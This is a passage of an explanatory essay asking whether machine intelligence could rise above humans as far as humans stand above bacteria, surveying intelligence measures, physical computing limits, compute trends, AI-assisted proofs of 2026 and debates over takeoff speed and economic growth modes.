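| Large company | Unknown, probably at least as high as most of its staff | 0.00002 to 1 million | Decades or longer; several continents |

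The three measures differ on the size of the step, and they may also rank systems in different orders. The chess program may fall below the bacterium on the Legg–Hutter score, but it roughly ties with it or beats it on information rate. Levin himself does not think there is one correct ranking. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he treats intelligence as skill at finding a way through any kind of space, including the space of possible body shapes that an embryo's cells have to navigate. He adds that any estimate of a system's intelligence reflects the observer as much as the system.

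### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to look for a scale. He says there is no scientific evidence that a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus can be ranked by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. He therefore calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He also argues that engineers can never make one design best at everything, so specialized minds will outperform a general-purpose one. He expects AIs to be alien to people rather than superior to them.

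Some minds can be ranked even if intelligence has many dimensions. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, and it then ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Dominance probably cannot rank a squirrel against an octopus, but a human with a notebook and a laboratory comes close to dominating a bacterium at any task that involves using information. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence rests on a similar idea. It is inspired by the Legg–Hutter score but would work without it, and it allows for uneven abilities as long as the weakest meet the required standard.

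Kelly's point about trade-offs is strongest when resources are fixed. A system with far more computing power could improve at many things at once and include specialists. Kelly accepts that machines as a class can outdo any person physically, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. That concession matters because a class of machines can count as one superintelligence.

Psychologists have also found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor g, and Legg and Hutter point out that it is compatible with intelligence having many dimensions. But g describes differences among humans, so it can't be used to compare humans with bacteria.

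Dominance can rank minds, but it doesn't measure the distances between them. It can therefore give "smarter than humans" a clear meaning, but "as much smarter than humans as humans are than bacteria" has no clear meaning until someone picks a scale.

### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how unfamiliar the new tasks are.

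By this standard Deep Blue has hardly any intelligence, since its skill came from its engineers. Legg and Hutter similarly say that Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. E. coli also got nearly all its skill in advance, from its genes. Its efficiency at learning new skills is close to zero, so the ratio of a human's efficiency to its own is either enormous or undefined. Companies are harder to judge because they can acquire a skill overnight by hiring someone who has it, and it is unclear whether that counts as learning.

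By Zheng and Meister's figures, humans take in little information. Someone who absorbed it at a memory champion's pace for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than four gigabytes, on top of the gigabyte or so in their DNA. Tegmark's estimate of 100 terabytes for the brain's connections is for how much the brain could store, not how much anyone learns. Language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so Chollet would say that their skills make them look more intelligent than they are. Genewein and colleagues also caution against comparing a trained model directly with an ideal learner. It is fair to compare the ideal learner with the model's design and training method, or to compare the trained model with an ideal learner that has seen the same data.

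How a system got its skills matters a great deal for predicting how it will handle something new, but much less to anyone affected by what it does. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let users gain permissions they should not have. An attacker could exploit those flaws no matter how much training the AI had needed to find them. Zheng and Meister imagine engineers redesigning roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, so that humans have to keep off the roads as snails should keep off highways now. Those roads would be dangerous to humans even if no one could say how much more intelligent the machines were.

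What a mind can achieve also depends on things other than intelligence. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of brainpower holds back progress. Research on ageing, for instance, needs experiments on living cells, and thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. A huge gain in intelligence could therefore have a fairly modest effect, at least for a while.

### Amount, kind and consequence

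A leap in intelligence can be as large as the one from bacteria to humans in amount, in kind or in consequence, and the five premises do not all require the same meaning of "as large".

The premise that intelligence rose between bacteria and humans requires only a difference in kind, not a numerical measure. Learning and language made such a difference by bringing new ways of gaining abilities.

Only the premise that a rise "of like size" is possible above humans is worded in a way that requires an amount, and nobody can assess it as it stands because it doesn't specify a measure. Machines have already made such a rise in reading speed, but one may be mathematically impossible on the Legg–Hutter score. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about consequences, that machines could change the world as much as humans have, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on anything stronger.

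The premise that machines could bring this about quickly rests on Good's mechanism, which requires machines to get better at designing machines. Researchers can track improvement in that one ability without a general scale of intelligence.

The premise about influence is mainly about consequence, because people who want to shape future minds care about what they will do. Kind also matters, because it affects how a mind can be influenced. Levin arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour: rewiring for a clock, a new setting for a thermostat, rewards for an animal, reasons for a person. A new kind of mind might respond to none of these, or to something nobody has thought of.

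The premise about spreading through the universe requires only that a system have large effects. A probe that could travel between stars and build copies of itself might fill a galaxy without being more intelligent than the people who launched it.

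## How much room there is above human intelligence

There are good reasons to think humans are not near the upper limit of intelligence. If they were, a further rise "of like size" would be impossible on any measure.

### Why evolution would not have reached the top

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and greater intelligence has drawbacks by that measure. Brains use a great deal of energy, and more mothers would have died giving birth to babies with much larger heads. Evolution also works by small changes to existing bodies, so it can get stuck on a design that no small change would improve, even if a very different design would be far better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concludes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had found the most efficient way to build an intelligent system.

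The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that humans filled this niche because they got there first, and the first species to cross a threshold has usually only just crossed it.

People differ a lot in intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann founded game theory as a discipline, among many other achievements, with a brain of roughly normal size. So the typical human mind is well short of what even a human-sized brain can do.

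The same essay compares intelligence with speed. A peregrine falcon reaches 240 miles per hour, and the fastest rockets reach about 36,000, which is 150 times as fast. Rockets burn more fuel than any bird could carry, and machine intelligence might similarly overtake people by using more energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw millions of times more.

These arguments make it very unlikely that humans are at the top, but they don't show how far away the top is.

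### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. More computing power can make each chain of reasoning run faster or let a system follow many chains at once. Working memory can also be far larger than a person's, and AI systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.

A program can also move to a faster or more economical computer, perhaps even while it is running. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause a copy or restore it from a backup.

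Copies of an AI system can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them, so each copy benefits from the experience of all the others. Humans have to compress what they know into words, which listeners then have to interpret.

Digital machines also have disadvantages. Brains are partly analogue, and analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues report, also suggests that it has been useful for people to take in and pass on information slowly, because this forces them to form deep, compact models of the world. A machine that can take in far more might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of these models anyway, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

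### A factor of ten billion in a decade

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm does a job with a third of the computation, the effect is the same as owning three times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of roughly the past decade:

- Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year.
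- Spending on hardware grows 2.5 times a year.
- Algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

These factors multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Tenfold growth every year for ten years gives a total increase of 10¹⁰, or ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that its owners can run today, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

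The spending trend is the least likely to last. Growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by about 9,500 over a decade. The world produces roughly $110 trillion a year, so a yearly budget that started above about $12 billion would end up larger than the world economy, unless that economy had also grown enormously. Companies already spend far more than $12 billion a year on AI hardware.

Genewein and colleagues also calculate that, even without any growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. Even if no AI system ever became more capable than today's best, ordinary people would be able to afford the kind of run that recently produced a major mathematical proof.

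But effective compute is only an input, and ten times as much of it does not necessarily make a system ten times as intelligent. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

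They are more confident that millions of machines working together at high speed could amount to a superintelligence, even if individual systems got stuck at the human level. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is less sure. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but nobody knows whether such gains continue without limit, and decisions do not clearly get better as more people take part.

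### How far physics would let computers go

A computer has to use energy to erase information. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that the minimum for each bit is the temperature times Boltzmann's constant times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69, or roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A watt is one joule per second, so 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows about ten erasures for each basic operation of arithmetic, which leaves 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Hutter cites estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. These estimates come from counting brain cells and their connections, simulating tiny pieces of brain, and comparing the hearing part of the brain with speech-recognition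 software.

| | Power | Operations per second | In human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Chips of 2025 | 20 watts | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1/50 to 1/5 |
| Computer at Landauer's limit | 20 watts | 7 × 10²⁰ | 70,000 to 700,000 |
| Computer at the limit, using the Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10⁴⁶ | 10³⁰ to 10³¹ |

By these estimates, the brain still does more computation per unit of energy than the chips of 2025, but it is far from the physical limit. A computer that used all the Sun's light at that limit could do the work of at least 10³⁰ brains, or about 10²⁰ times the present human population. Real machines would fall short, because computing quickly takes more than the minimum energy each time information is erased. But colder computers have a lower minimum, and "reversible" computers, which avoid erasing information, might get around the limit altogether.

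Forethought estimates the room for improvement by adding up orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It calls its work a rough research note, and some of its steps are little more than guesses.

Chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before they reach Landauer's limit. Producing more of them could add another five orders of magnitude of computing power, because AI chips used perhaps 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate, so their share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Capturing all the Sun's light in space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

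Software is the largest part of the Earth-based estimate, at about 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. A future AI system trained with 10²⁹ operations, each as useful as one of the brain's, would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they study is of poor quality, and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. This second gain is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody has ever seen a learner that efficient.

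The total room for growth is about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with the Sun's entire output. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of one order of magnitude a year, the room on Earth would run out in 23 years, so growth would have to slow within a generation or so. Forethought thinks it could slow much earlier, because of regulation or because improvements get harder to find.

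### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, accepts that machines could be much faster than people but denies that any machine could be to humans what humans are to ants.

Rees takes the opposite view. A chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, he says, so there may be aspects of reality that human brains can't grasp. Deutsch's reply, in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, is that this "cannot be so". He gives his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel:

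1. With enough time and memory, a human brain could run any program that any computer can run. Computer scientists call such a system universal, or Turing-complete, after Alan Turing's idealised computer, the Turing machine.
2. The only limits on what a brain can compute are therefore its speed and its memory.
3. People can extend both. They have used pencil and paper as extra memory for centuries, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
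4. Special brain parts for love or mathematical insight would not change this. Each such part only sends signals and chemicals to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could do the same job.

Deutsch calls humans universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other mind can understand. If this is right, the rise from bacteria to humans included a step to universality that could not be repeated, because no mind can be more general than a universal one. A further leap could be of any size, but it would be a leap in degree rather than in kind.

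One can test the objection by imagining a person with unlimited paper and time who carries out an AI's program by hand, at one operation a second. If the AI is about as powerful as a human brain, one second of its thinking involves at least 10¹⁵ operations, which would take the person 32 million years. With a thousand results on each sheet, the paper would stack a quarter of the way to the Moon. Reproducing one second of work by the 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit would take the person about 20 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

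The person would eventually reach the same answer, so Deutsch is right in principle. In practice, the difference between getting an answer now and getting it after the stars have burned out amounts to a difference in kind. A home computer from the 1980s is also universal if it has unlimited memory, but nobody could use one to run a modern language model, even though it lacks only speed and memory.

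The person could also follow the instructions for millions of years without learning what they are for. Deutsch, who is more interested in explanations than in answers, would say that the person could learn the explanation too. That may be true of explanations that can be divided into pieces small enough for a human mind to hold, but the universality of the brain doesn't settle whether all explanations can be.

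A reply to Deutsch in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that no brain is truly universal, because that would require infinite memory. People also can't wipe their brains and load new ones, so the categories they are born with may limit them permanently. Quantitative limits therefore restrict which ideas a person can entertain, and "there is no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity". AIs are also finite, but their limits may be looser.

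Patel doubts that people can expand their speed and memory as easily as Deutsch assumes. He also points out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asks whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, apart from people with brain damage, they lack software, meaning culture and motivation, and could acquire it. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. This suggests a problem for his view, because if two brains with such similar hardware can differ as much as an ape's and a person's, better software might also make a very large difference above the human level. Deutsch would answer that humans already have the one program that matters.

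Extending the human mind with computers may not keep people level with machines. Hutter argues that if an augmented brain kept growing, nearly all the growth would be in the artificial part, until the biological part made no difference. People might then equal machines, as Deutsch claims, but they would have largely become machines themselves.

### Limits on every mind

According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can compute. An exact Legg–Hutter score, for example, cannot be computed, because no method can tell in general which programs run forever.

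Fox explains why exotic physics probably wouldn't offer a way around this limit. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics describes everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though sometimes very slowly. So an ordinary computer could eventually work out anything that any physical process can. New physics might make some problems faster to solve, as quantum computers do for factoring large numbers, but it wouldn't solve problems that an ordinary computer could never solve. Humans face the same limit, so it is no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

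Computational complexity is about problems that a computer could solve, but not in a reasonable time. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, as in some searches through every combination, ten billion times more effective compute would allow only 33 more items. All 32 of Forethought's orders of magnitude would allow about 106 more.

This barrier often matters little, because a good approximation is usually enough and can take very little computation. Genewein and colleagues use chess as an example. A superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search far too many possible games, but programs play superbly without doing so. Often, though, the only way to find out how good an approximation a problem allows is to look for one. Some of the barriers are also unproven assumptions. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate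 refutations of a standard one, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly the work in certain searches must grow as the problems get larger.

Chaos limits prediction because tiny measurement errors in a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. No matter how intelligent a mind was, it could not predict next year's weather, because nobody can measure today's air precisely enough. It could still do a lot with short forecasts, or build things that work in any weather.

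### AIXI, a ceiling nobody can build

Hutter's AIXI is the most intelligent agent that anyone has defined mathematically. It starts by treating every environment that a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward across the possibilities that remain. It explores only when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it loses by exploring.

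No agent can beat AIXI on the Legg–Hutter score, the average over many environments described earlier, but a specialist may do better in a particular environment. AIXI also has to learn from evidence and makes mistakes at first, so even the best possible mind can learn only so much from a given amount of data.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation it requires. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions need enormous increases in power for small gains. AIXI is also an awkward model of a real machine, since it cannot represent itself as part of the world it predicts.

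How much room a ceiling leaves depends on how far below it humans are. Hutter considers the possibility that humans are already close to the ceiling, so that AIs with enormous computing power would be more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so. He doubts this but says he can't rule it out. His best argument against it is that humans differ from dogs, and dogs from worms, by more than speed, and that there is no good reason to think this series ends with humans.

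He also shows that the room for improvement depends on the task. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, anyone who never lost would already be as intelligent as possible. In a world of chess, a perfect strategy exists but is out of reach, so there is always room to improve. The real world is much richer than chess, but it contains plenty of tasks that are more like noughts and crosses, such as tying shoelaces, where a superintelligence would have very little advantage over a person.

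Hutter also points out that a tiny advantage in score might decide which of two rival agents survives, just as a sprinter can win everything by a hundredth of a second.

### Whether more intelligence keeps paying off

Many people who accept that machines could become far more intelligent doubt that this would change the world proportionately. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that AIs could far surpass today's human experts. It is much less sure that large numbers of such AIs could build science-fiction technology within a couple of years, because a shortage of very capable workers may not be the main thing holding technology back.

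Slow experiments, which Kelly also stressed, limit how far faster thinking can speed up research. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only make it twice as fast. If thinking took up 90% of the time, the project would go ten times faster. These figures are not hard limits, because better thinking can also reduce the waiting, through better-chosen experiments or simulations that replace some of them. But Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate a complex new organism, or an economy, precisely enough over long periods, so some real experiments will still be necessary.

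Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, a strong sign of diminishing returns. AI could partly make up for this. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades, but with effective compute growing tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers could increase that much in little more than a year at the same cost. They would help with the thinking, but not necessarily with the laboratory work.

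A more specific worry is that AI systems learn mostly from human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier". They imagine training a modern AI on as much text as is used today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a system would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If this is right, AI systems may become extremely fast and knowledgeable users of human concepts but be much slower to invent their own. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question, and large groups of such systems might still far outperform people.

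### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for the first signs of superhuman ability, because it has none of the delays of laboratory work and computers can check the answers.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced the fluid-flow proof mentioned earlier, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on the problem, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In October OpenAI released more than 370 further results, most of them from a single prompt. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as people say chess and Go have been. Neither game has strictly been solved, because nobody knows how to play either perfectly, but programs play both much better than people do.

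On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

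The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people ran the code within a day and got the same result. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier statement.

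No one yet understands the proof, however. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, which is fast for new mathematics, one reading would take 68 years. This is close to a real case of Deutsch's person with unlimited paper. Deutsch would presumably expect people to find a much shorter explanation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that extracting the ideas will take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results of that day by how well "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last.

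AI also found mistakes quickly. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had found problems in it.

These results show that humans are not at the ceiling in mathematics. Machines have helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years, and they have solved many lesser ones with almost no guidance. This is superhuman performance in one important field, but superintelligence requires it in virtually all fields, including those with slow experiments and no automatic way to check an answer. The Riemann proof also took months of expert guidance from Alpöge, so it is better evidence of what a person and a machine can do together than of what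 a machine can do alone.

The proof doesn't settle whether the abstraction barrier is real. One number theorist told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory that humans developed in the past 50 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities say it also contains new ideas. Until people work out what these ideas are, it's hard to say whether Claude invented new concepts or combined existing ones in new ways.

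The practical effects may also be modest. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people predict the weather or model the climate, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do.

A leap comparable to the one from bacteria to humans would be much larger than anything seen so far. People came up with the Riemann hypothesis, wrote the programs that checked the proof, and may well eventually understand that proof, while a bacterium can't pose, check or understand any human mathematics.

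## What past transitions suggest about speed

Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, machines might take centuries to reach it. The premise that they could reach it quickly rests partly on Good's idea of machines designing better machines, and partly on the fact that life and human society have both sped up abruptly before.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago. Human brains are now three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees still use sticks and stones. If modest changes to a brain can make such a large difference in power, modest changes to an AI might too, and engineers work much faster than evolution.

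In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses this history to argue against the idea that each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more resources. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to modern humans as it took to get from Australopithecus, an earlier and more ape-like relative, to Homo erectus. Modern humans did not need brains a hundred times as large either. He also points out that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, natural selection could have shrunk the brain and saved energy. Brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used.

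Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the human case as a threshold effect in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Brains got slightly bigger and better, one step at a time, until a huge gap in ability opened. They admit that nobody knows what the threshold was, so nobody can tell how far today's AI systems are from a similar one. They suggest that reaching it might take only a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new design and a decade of research.

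Size alone seems unlikely to explain the leap from chimpanzees to humans. By the figures on the same page, OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, about a thousandfold in four years. That is like repeating the increase in size from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's five times in a row. The models became far more useful, but none of them gained the kind of lead over the rest of the world that humans have over chimpanzees. In 2013 Yudkowsky himself thought that most of the difference between the two species came from how their brains work rather than their size.

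### How much of the gap is culture

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding thinks the argument gives individual brains too much credit. Chimpanzees even beat humans on some tests of working memory. The first humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn physics as people have now, but there was no physics yet to teach them. Their descendants became powerful over many thousands of years by talking to each other and improving the tools they inherited. Vinding calls this a step from zero to one. A species can go from having no science to having some only once, and he expects later improvements to matter less.

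The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates how much culture sped things up:

1. A brain adjusts itself at least twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation.
2. Without culture, nearly all of that learning dies with the animal, and evolution makes only one small change to the genes per generation.
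3. If culture saves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genes can change.

On this account, humans advanced rapidly because they found a way around a bottleneck that had wasted almost everything animals learned. AI developers never had that bottleneck, because they train one large model on the written record of human culture without discarding the results of billions of steps of learning. Pope therefore sees no comparable waste that a small improvement could turn into a sudden gain.

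Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, made a related argument in 2018, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or for passing on knowledge, so it could easily miss a simple change that would have made them much better at both. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

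Yudkowsky expects that one AI project could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else, with little warning. Vinding expects AI to advance along with the whole economy and thinks a sudden takeoff by a single system is unlikely. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible, because AIs could do AI research or gather their own data, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human takeoff and easier to experiment on beforehand. Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still seem very fast to most people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a faster takeoff about one chance in three.

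The argument from culture also has weaknesses. Many birds and mammals learn from each other, but nothing like human history followed, so social learning alone cannot have been enough. Ngo points out that a skill animals copy correctly 95% of the time lasts twice as long on average as one they copy correctly 90% of the time. Culture may therefore be worth little until copying becomes accurate, and a great deal after that. If so, even a designer who selected for usefulness all along would see a sudden jump. AI researchers can also overlook useful ideas, as many did when they dismissed neural networks for years. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful.

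Yudkowsky accepts that humans reached a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but he doubts that they have fully crossed it. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while AIs might transfer complete skills to each other. He considers the reply that the first small step across might bring most of the benefit, but asks why, in that case, the gains after the printing press seem well above those from speech or writing.

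AI might have a similar bottleneck. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions poor long-term memory and difficulty with continuous learning as possible gaps. To the extent that an AI forgets what it works out on the job, it is like Pope's animals, and fixing this could bring a large gain at once. The gain would probably be far smaller than 100,000-fold, since developers can already use what AIs produce to train the next model.

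Culture probably explains most of the difference in power. Human brains changed little between the first farms and the Moon landing, while human abilities grew enormously. This greatly weakens the case for expecting a small change in an AI's design to transform its power overnight. AI could still develop quickly, since cultural change was itself very fast compared with biological evolution.

### Hanson's growth modes

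The economist Robin Hanson (1998) studied the growth of the world economy in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He took estimates of total output over the past two million years, most of them derived from population estimates, and fitted them with a curve made of three periods of steady exponential growth.

| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Start of dominance | Doublings so attributed |
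|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In Hanson's curve, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that industry becomes the larger part only in 2020. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he thought the doubling time was approaching 6.3 years.

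Each mode of growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, and that it then starts as a small, fast-growing sector and eventually determines the growth rate of the whole economy. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks for a year would become about 67 million times larger. The new mode might not last a year, however. Foraging and farming each brought about eight or nine doublings, which would take only four months at that rate.

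Hanson's three estimates come from three speed-ups, which is very little evidence for such a dramatic forecast. One of the three compares foraging with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, and brain size is not a measure of output, so only two are left. Another of his curves fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives the next mode a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

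The predicted dates have not been accurate either. If industry had lasted for only as many doublings as foraging or farming, his preferred curve would have put the next growth mode in 1976 or 1996. Growth also has not moved toward a doubling every 6.3 years. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long successive doublings of world output have taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer.

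Hanson is open about much of this. An abstract of Hanson's paper says only that history "weakly suggests" a faster mode.

*Testing My Growth Model* calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor", but still forecasts a change within about a century to an economy that doubles every month or faster. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* had built an elaborate model of long-run growth but, because the data are so bad, doubted that such mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate.

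Past transitions show only that today's growth rate is not fixed. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, both times without any change in the human brain.

### A model of the feedback

No past transition involved a mind that could redesign itself. Farmers and factory owners invested their gains in land, tools and schools, but they could not make their own neurons faster. Yudkowsky gives this as a reason to expect AI to grow faster than anything in human history.

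A simple model shows what that depends on:

Growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the capability of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given chip.
- **R** is research effort.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well extra effort adds up. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as software improves.
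- **c** is a constant that sets the starting speed.

While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies add people and equipment. If AIs instead do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as capable does twice as much research. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if β is larger. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

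| λ | β | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 months | 2.5 days | 2.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. When λ/β is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, which is 7.7 years when the ratio is 1.4. This is hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend the curve into an S shape well before it reaches infinity, but they do not know where.

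Delays also affect how fast a feedback loop runs. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the total doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI feedback loop that needs new chip factories can run only as fast as they are built, while one that works through software alone could run much faster.

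The history of chip research gives a rough estimate of λ/β. From 1971 to 2014, chip performance doubled about every two years, or about 21.5 doublings in total, while research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Because performance grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, which makes λ/β about 21.5 ÷ 4.2, or 5.

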